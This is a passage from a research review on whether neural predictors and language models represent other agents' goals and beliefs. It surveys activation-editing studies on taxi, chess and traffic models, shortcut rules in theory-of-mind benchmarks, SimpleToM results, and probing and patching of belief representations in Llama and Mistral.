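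Other researchers have built labelled concepts into game-playing agents. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lets an expert correct an agent's concepts during a game. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) changes the concepts to identify which features of other agents a team relies on to coordinate, and to detect "lazy" agents. As in the pedestrian example, the designers chose the variables in advance.

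### Predictors trained without these labels

Few experiments have intervened on predictors that had to learn their own variables for other agents. None of the experiments below changes a goal that the network inferred from an actor's behaviour.

The closest work to editing a predictor's goals or beliefs is a study of interacting automata by Ehrlich and colleagues, who replaced a transformer's belief about one automaton with another belief. When they blended the two beliefs, the predictions fell between those each belief produced alone. This suggests that the transformer had learned a general relationship between beliefs and predictions rather than just memorising cases. However, these beliefs are the transformer's own estimates of an automaton's memory, so they are neither goals nor the automaton's view of the world.

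In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) edited something more like a goal. They studied a transformer that predicts a taxi's next turn in Manhattan from its starting point, destination and turns so far. They found a "goal compass" in the network, a pattern of activity that encodes the direction from the taxi's current position to its destination. When they fixed the compass at a chosen direction, the predicted route followed that direction for the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, the predicted turns remained legal, but the routes often failed to reach distant destinations. The network therefore represents the direction of the goal separately from the layout of the streets.

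However, editing the compass sets the taxi's direction rather than its goal. With its compass fixed at north, the taxi keeps heading north wherever its destination is, much as the edited habit on board B sends the actor right whichever toy is there. To edit the goal, researchers would have to change the stored destination and check that the compass turns as the taxi moves. The destination was also part of the input, so the transformer never had to infer it.

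Two other edits show how the network uses the destination. Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network then predicted, in at least one case, the turn that would reach the destination. They also found a single direction in the network's activity that controls how directly the taxi travels, from wandering at random to taking the shortest route. This direction resembles β in the model of noisy rationality, though nobody had built it into the network.

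Researchers must distinguish an actor's beliefs from the predictor's own knowledge. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human chess moves from the position and the players' ratings. The study used positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, were about 96% accurate at every rating. The network therefore encodes a threat even when it predicts that the player will ignore it, and decoding the threat doesn't show whether the network represents the player as having seen it.

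When Jiao and colleagues strengthened the features related to these concepts, the share of best moves predicted for the weakest players rose from 14.4% to 42.7%. Strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%. The edit changed how knowledge of the position affected the predicted move, while the player's goal of winning stayed the same. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) likewise describes an edit to a player's estimated skill, which raised the model's win rate by a factor of up to 2.6 in games that began from random positions.

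In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) changed the speed that a traffic-prediction network predicted for a vehicle by editing the network's hidden state. They applied principal component analysis to the differences in the network's activity between slow and fast road users, then added a multiple of the main direction of variation to the hidden state. The predicted speed changed almost in proportion to the size of the edit. In one example, raising the speed also changed the predicted route so that it still fitted the lanes. The effects of editing a behavioural feature can therefore depend on the road layout, so a researcher testing for a goal variable has to check that the new route leads to the new goal.

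The edits were also less specific than their names. The acceleration edit pointed in almost the same direction as the speed edit (11.5 degrees apart) and the pedestrian-to-vehicle edit (6.8 degrees apart), so adding any of the three would change much the same thing.

ToMnet would be a good model for the full test, since the one targeted edit that Rabinowitz and colleagues describe changed a wall-following habit rather than a goal. Their training actors came in sets of four that differed only in favourite colour, so swapping character embeddings within a set would change the goal without changing the habits. If replacing a pink-seeker's embedding with a blue-seeker's made ToMnet predict a path to the blue object in unfamiliar mazes, including some with long detours, the embedding would contain a goal variable.

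When the predictor is itself a player, editing its representation of a co-player's goal should also change its own move if its best move depends on that goal. In the game with three landmarks, suppose the player is heading for landmark 3 while its partners head for 1 and 2. If a researcher edits the player's hidden layer to change the second partner's target from 2 to 3, the player should turn towards 2. An edit to the player's own plan could have the same result, so the researcher would also need to test situations in which the partner's target doesn't affect the player's best move. In those situations, an edit that changes only the partner's goal should leave the player's move unchanged.

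## Evidence from language models

Language models learn to predict the next word in a text. Much of that text is about people who want things, misunderstand situations and act accordingly, so a model that predicts it well has to predict what people do. Text meets two conditions of the compression argument, because stories contain far too many goals and situations to list the reactions in a table. The third condition, that actors plan well, holds only roughly for people.

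Researchers have tested language models on theory of mind more than any other kind of predictor, mostly by asking them questions. Most of these studies use chat models, whose further training to follow instructions and give helpful answers can affect what they predict.

### Simple rules that solve the benchmarks

A typical test gives the model a short story and a question about where a character thinks an object is. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, report that Michal Kosinski claimed in 2023 that theory of mind had emerged in models after GPT-3, while Tomer Ullman and others found that slight changes to the stories could alter the results. Newer models do much better. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned about 100% probability to the container that matched a character's false belief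 and 0% to the one that held the object. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) also reports large improvements over two years.

A model can score well without tracking beliefs if the stories follow a pattern. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in eight benchmarks. They had a language model propose simple rules, turned each rule into a short program and tested it on questions the language model had not seen. They found strong patterns in four of the eight benchmarks.

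| Benchmark | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Name the place where the object was when the first character in the question left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | Name the only or most prominent room, or else the last container mentioned | 87% |
| ToMi | If the question says "really" or "now", name the last container; if it says "beginning", name the first | 75% |
| FANToM | Say that someone knows a fact if their name appears in the relevant excerpt; reject any option containing "does not provide" | 86% where the rules apply |

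The rules beat GPT-4o by more than ten percentage points, but some of them provide little evidence about how a model handles beliefs. ToMi's rules answer questions about where an object is or was, which do not concern anyone's beliefs. Hi-ToM includes nested questions such as "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?" Its rule leaves out only what Anne knows about Sally, and applying it still requires working out what Anne saw before she left.

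Training a model on a theory-of-mind benchmark can teach it the benchmark's rules. When Zhong and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ExploreToM, its accuracy on that benchmark rose from 62% to 94–96%, depending on the method. Its accuracy on Hi-ToM, a benchmark with a different pattern, fell from 44% to about 35%.

The researchers did not retest models on these four benchmarks with the patterns removed, but they ran a similar test on OpenToM, a benchmark that had passed their check. They trained one copy of the model on correct answers alone and used reinforcement learning to train another to write out its reasoning before answering. They then used GPT-5 to change a detail in each story, such as replacing "likes" with "dislikes", so that the correct answer changed.

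| Training on OpenToM | Original stories | Rewritten stories | Originals answered correctly that stayed correct after rewriting, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Answers only | 83.1% | 66.0% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 89.1% | 81.2% | 79% |

The last column follows from the other two. If a model is right on 89.1% of the original stories and 81.2% of the rewritten ones, it must be right on both versions of at least 70.3% of the stories, which is 79% of the originals it got right.

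The rewritten stories work like conflict cases, since any cue the edit left in place still points to the old answer. The model trained on answers alone seems to have relied more on such cues. Its score also fell from 67.5% to 56.8% on ToMATO, a benchmark of conversations it had not trained on, while the model trained to reason improved to 70.4%. Weaker patterns may remain in both benchmarks, because the check flagged a rule only if it beat guessing by at least 20 points.

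### Questions with several layers of belief

Nested questions can also be easier than they look. If Sally, Anne and Tom all watch a marble go into a box and see each other watching, that one event settles where Sally thinks Anne thinks Tom thinks the marble is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted how many different events a reader needs to work out what Sally thinks, what Sally thinks Anne thinks, and so on. Only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions, which have four layers of belief, needed a separate event for every layer.

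Without extended reasoning, GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 92.0% of newly written questions with one layer of belief and 32.5% of those with four. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 69.5% to 16.0%. With extended reasoning, four leading models averaged 60.5% on the four-layer questions.

People who could not reread the stories got 6.7% of the four-layer questions right, compared with 41.7% of control questions that had the same number of layers but could be answered in an easier way. Because people also find such questions hard, a low score on them is weak evidence that a predictor has no belief variable.

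The benefit of reasoning seems to depend on the test. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models generally did no better than comparable non-reasoning models. On Hi-ToM, some reasoning models improved greatly when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options.

### Naming a belief without predicting the action

A reader who knows what someone believes should be able to predict what that person will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can do this, using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, given that she paid, whether this was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which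 might prompt a model to consider what someone knows. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The first three models date from 2024 and the last two from 2025. GPT-5 almost always recognised that Mary was unaware of the mould, but in about a third of the stories it predicted that the person would act as if they knew.

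The mental-state scores alone don't show that the model tracks what a character knows. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "not aware" would score 100%. Matched stories in which Mary has opened the can would test this.

The low scores are more informative. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on judgment, far below chance, so it must have had a systematic reason for calling sensible actions unreasonable. It seems to have judged people by facts that only the reader knew. An observer with a goal variable but no belief variable makes the same mistake when it predicts that an actor will go to where the ball now is. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, and its written reasoning did not address whether the neighbour knew about the snake.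 Training to give safe advice may have contributed, since an assistant ought to recommend calling animal control.

Reminding the models of their own answers about the mental state raised accuracy in predicting behaviour from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o and from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its accuracy only to 62.8%. These models could therefore use a belief to predict an action when the belief was in the prompt, but often did not do so without the reminder.

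Wagner and colleagues describe theory of mind as two steps, deciding whether to consider other minds and then drawing the right inference. They argue that most benchmarks make the first step obvious. A question about what Sally thinks makes it clear that her beliefs matter. SimpleToM's behaviour question does not mention Mary's knowledge, so the model has to decide for itself whether to consider what she knows.

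The gap persists in later tests of small models. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B recognised 99.4% of mental states in SimpleToM but predicted only 28.9% of actions. A reminder raised its accuracy on actions to 63.2%, and showing it an answered question from the same type of scenario raised it to 66.0%. The answered examples also lowered its accuracy on judgments from 26.2% to 14.0%, so the model had not learned to apply the belief generally. The gain on actions is also hard to interpret, because the correct action is always the one an unaware person would take, and the model could learn that pattern from an example.

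### Predicting the action without naming the belief

The opposite gap also occurs, with models doing better at applying mental states than at answering questions about beliefs. *Jev-ToM* (2026) reports this on BigToM, a benchmark about whether characters notice a change in their surroundings. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 65.0% of the belief questions correctly and 92.0% of those that required applying a mental state. DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 64.2% and 87.5%. The two sets contained different numbers of questions, so part of the gap may come from how hard they were.

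*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) used a more controlled design. A character named Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers asked GPT-4o which container Jason would open in 243 combinations of what the containers held, what he believed they held and which fruit he liked. A model that combines beliefs, desires and effort fitted GPT-4o's predictions better than any simpler model did, including one that always chose the nearby box, which is the right answer in 85% of cases.

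They then replaced the fruit with film genres and the containers with two films, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. The 243 problems had the same logical structure as before, so a general model of how desires and beliefs cause actions should have given matching answers. The correlation between GPT-4o's action predictions in the two settings was only 0.48. The correlation was 0.78 for the beliefs it inferred from actions, but 0.18 for the desires.

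Muchovej and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's inferences about mental states often did not fit its own predictions of actions. If a model infers that Jason likes oranges from the fact that he crossed the room, it should predict that a Jason who likes oranges would cross the room in the same situation, even if its theory of Jason is wrong. They ran these tests in November 2024, and newer models may be more consistent.

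When a language model states an agent's goal or belief, that statement is an output, like the belief reports that ToMnet learned to predict. The model may state a belief correctly without having used it to predict the agent's action. It may also represent the belief and use it to predict the action, but fail to express it correctly.

### Characters' beliefs in a model's activity

Researchers have to examine a model's internal activity to find out what information it uses. Zhu and colleagues, in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), trained linear probes on Mistral-7B's attention heads, the components that move information between words. The model was given a story and a statement about it. Some probes predicted whether the statement was true for a reader who knew everything, and others predicted whether the main character would believe it. Both could be recovered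 from some heads. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that models that process video contain similar signals for a character's belief.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* that editing the representations Zhu and colleagues found substantially changed the model's performance. The probes alone would be weaker evidence. Gu and colleagues point out that readers are told explicitly in BigToM stories that a character "sees" or "does not notice" something. A probe trained on such stories could be detecting only those phrases.

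Prakash and colleagues investigated how a language model answers questions about what characters believe. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers proposed that the model marks each character, object and drink as first or second in the story, and stores the marks for Carla and the cup together with the mark for coffee. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their marks to find "second drink", and then looks up which drink that was.

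They tested this by taking Llama-3-70B's activity at the last position before the answer in another story and copying it into the run on the original story. In the other story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, so the correct answer is "tea" and the mark is "first drink". Copying the activity from layers after the 56th changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying it from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story.

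"Beer" was not the correct answer in either story, so the researchers cannot simply have copied a finished answer. The copied activity must have contained something like "first drink", which the model then applied to the story it was reading. This is good evidence that the model was not relying on a surface cue, although all 80 cases came from one kind of story and the model had answered all of them correctly before the edit.

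The mechanism is less specific to beliefs than it appears here, because it could also answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", which requires no idea of what Carla thinks. A second experiment comes closer to finding a variable that represents belief. The researchers added sentences saying whether one character could observe the other, and told the model to answer "unknown" if a character would not know. They then replaced the model's internal activity for a sentence saying that a character could not see the other with activity from a story in which the character could. The answer changed from "unknown" to the drink, although the drinks in the story stayed the same. This edit worked on its own in layers 10 to 23. In later layers, it worked only if the researchers also replaced the activity for the question, which suggests that the model had by then stored a matching reference there.

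You and colleagues studied how Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B answer questions about nested beliefs by hiding one paragraph at a time from the models. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that settled the full question made the correct answer at least 100,000 times less probable. Many of the models' wrong answers would have been right for a question with fewer layers of belief. In those cases, hiding the paragraph that settled the simpler question usually had the largest effect, which shows that the models were using relevant evidence but for the wrong person's perspective.

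*Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI research system that found separate groups of attention heads for different kinds of belief in a language model. When the heads for other people's beliefs fail, the model's own knowledge overrides what a character thinks. When another group fails, a character's belief distorts the model's judgment of the facts. Amplifying one group steered answers towards that group's kind of belief. The groups developed gradually during training on text, so they did not come only from instructions in the prompt.

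### From text to recorded movements

Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, mention two ways to study theory of mind in neural networks. Researchers can train a network specifically for theory of mind, like ToMnet, or search a pretrained model for circuits that perform it. Methods developed for language models can also help researchers study networks that process observed movements.

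The edit that produced "beer" suggests which boards to use when swapping character embeddings in ToMnet. Suppose the embedding of an actor seeking a ball in the top left corner replaces that of an actor seeking a bear, on a board with the bear in the top right corner and the ball at the bottom. ToMnet should predict a walk to the top left if the embedding stores a place, or to the bottom, where neither actor was going, if it stores the goal "ball".

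The findings themselves apply less well to observer networks, because text names goals and beliefs. A model trained on millions of sentences like "Carla wants coffee" or "Bob thinks the cup is empty" receives something close to the labels that Doering and colleagues had to supply for their pedestrians. It also has separate words for Carla, the cup and the drink, and can attach information to each. An observer network is given a shape moving on a grid and has to learn without such labels that a goal would help explain the movement. The belief representations in Llama are therefore evidence that prediction can produce such variables when the data describe minds, but much weaker evidence that it would do so from movements alone.

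Removing words such as "thinks" from the story only partly reduces this advantage. In SimpleToM, the question about Mary's awareness still names the mental state, and the models did best on that question. A closer comparison would give a language model only a list of an actor's positions on several boards, with the objects marked by arbitrary symbols, and ask for the next move. Researchers could then repeat the swap by copying the model's activity between actors with different favourite objects.
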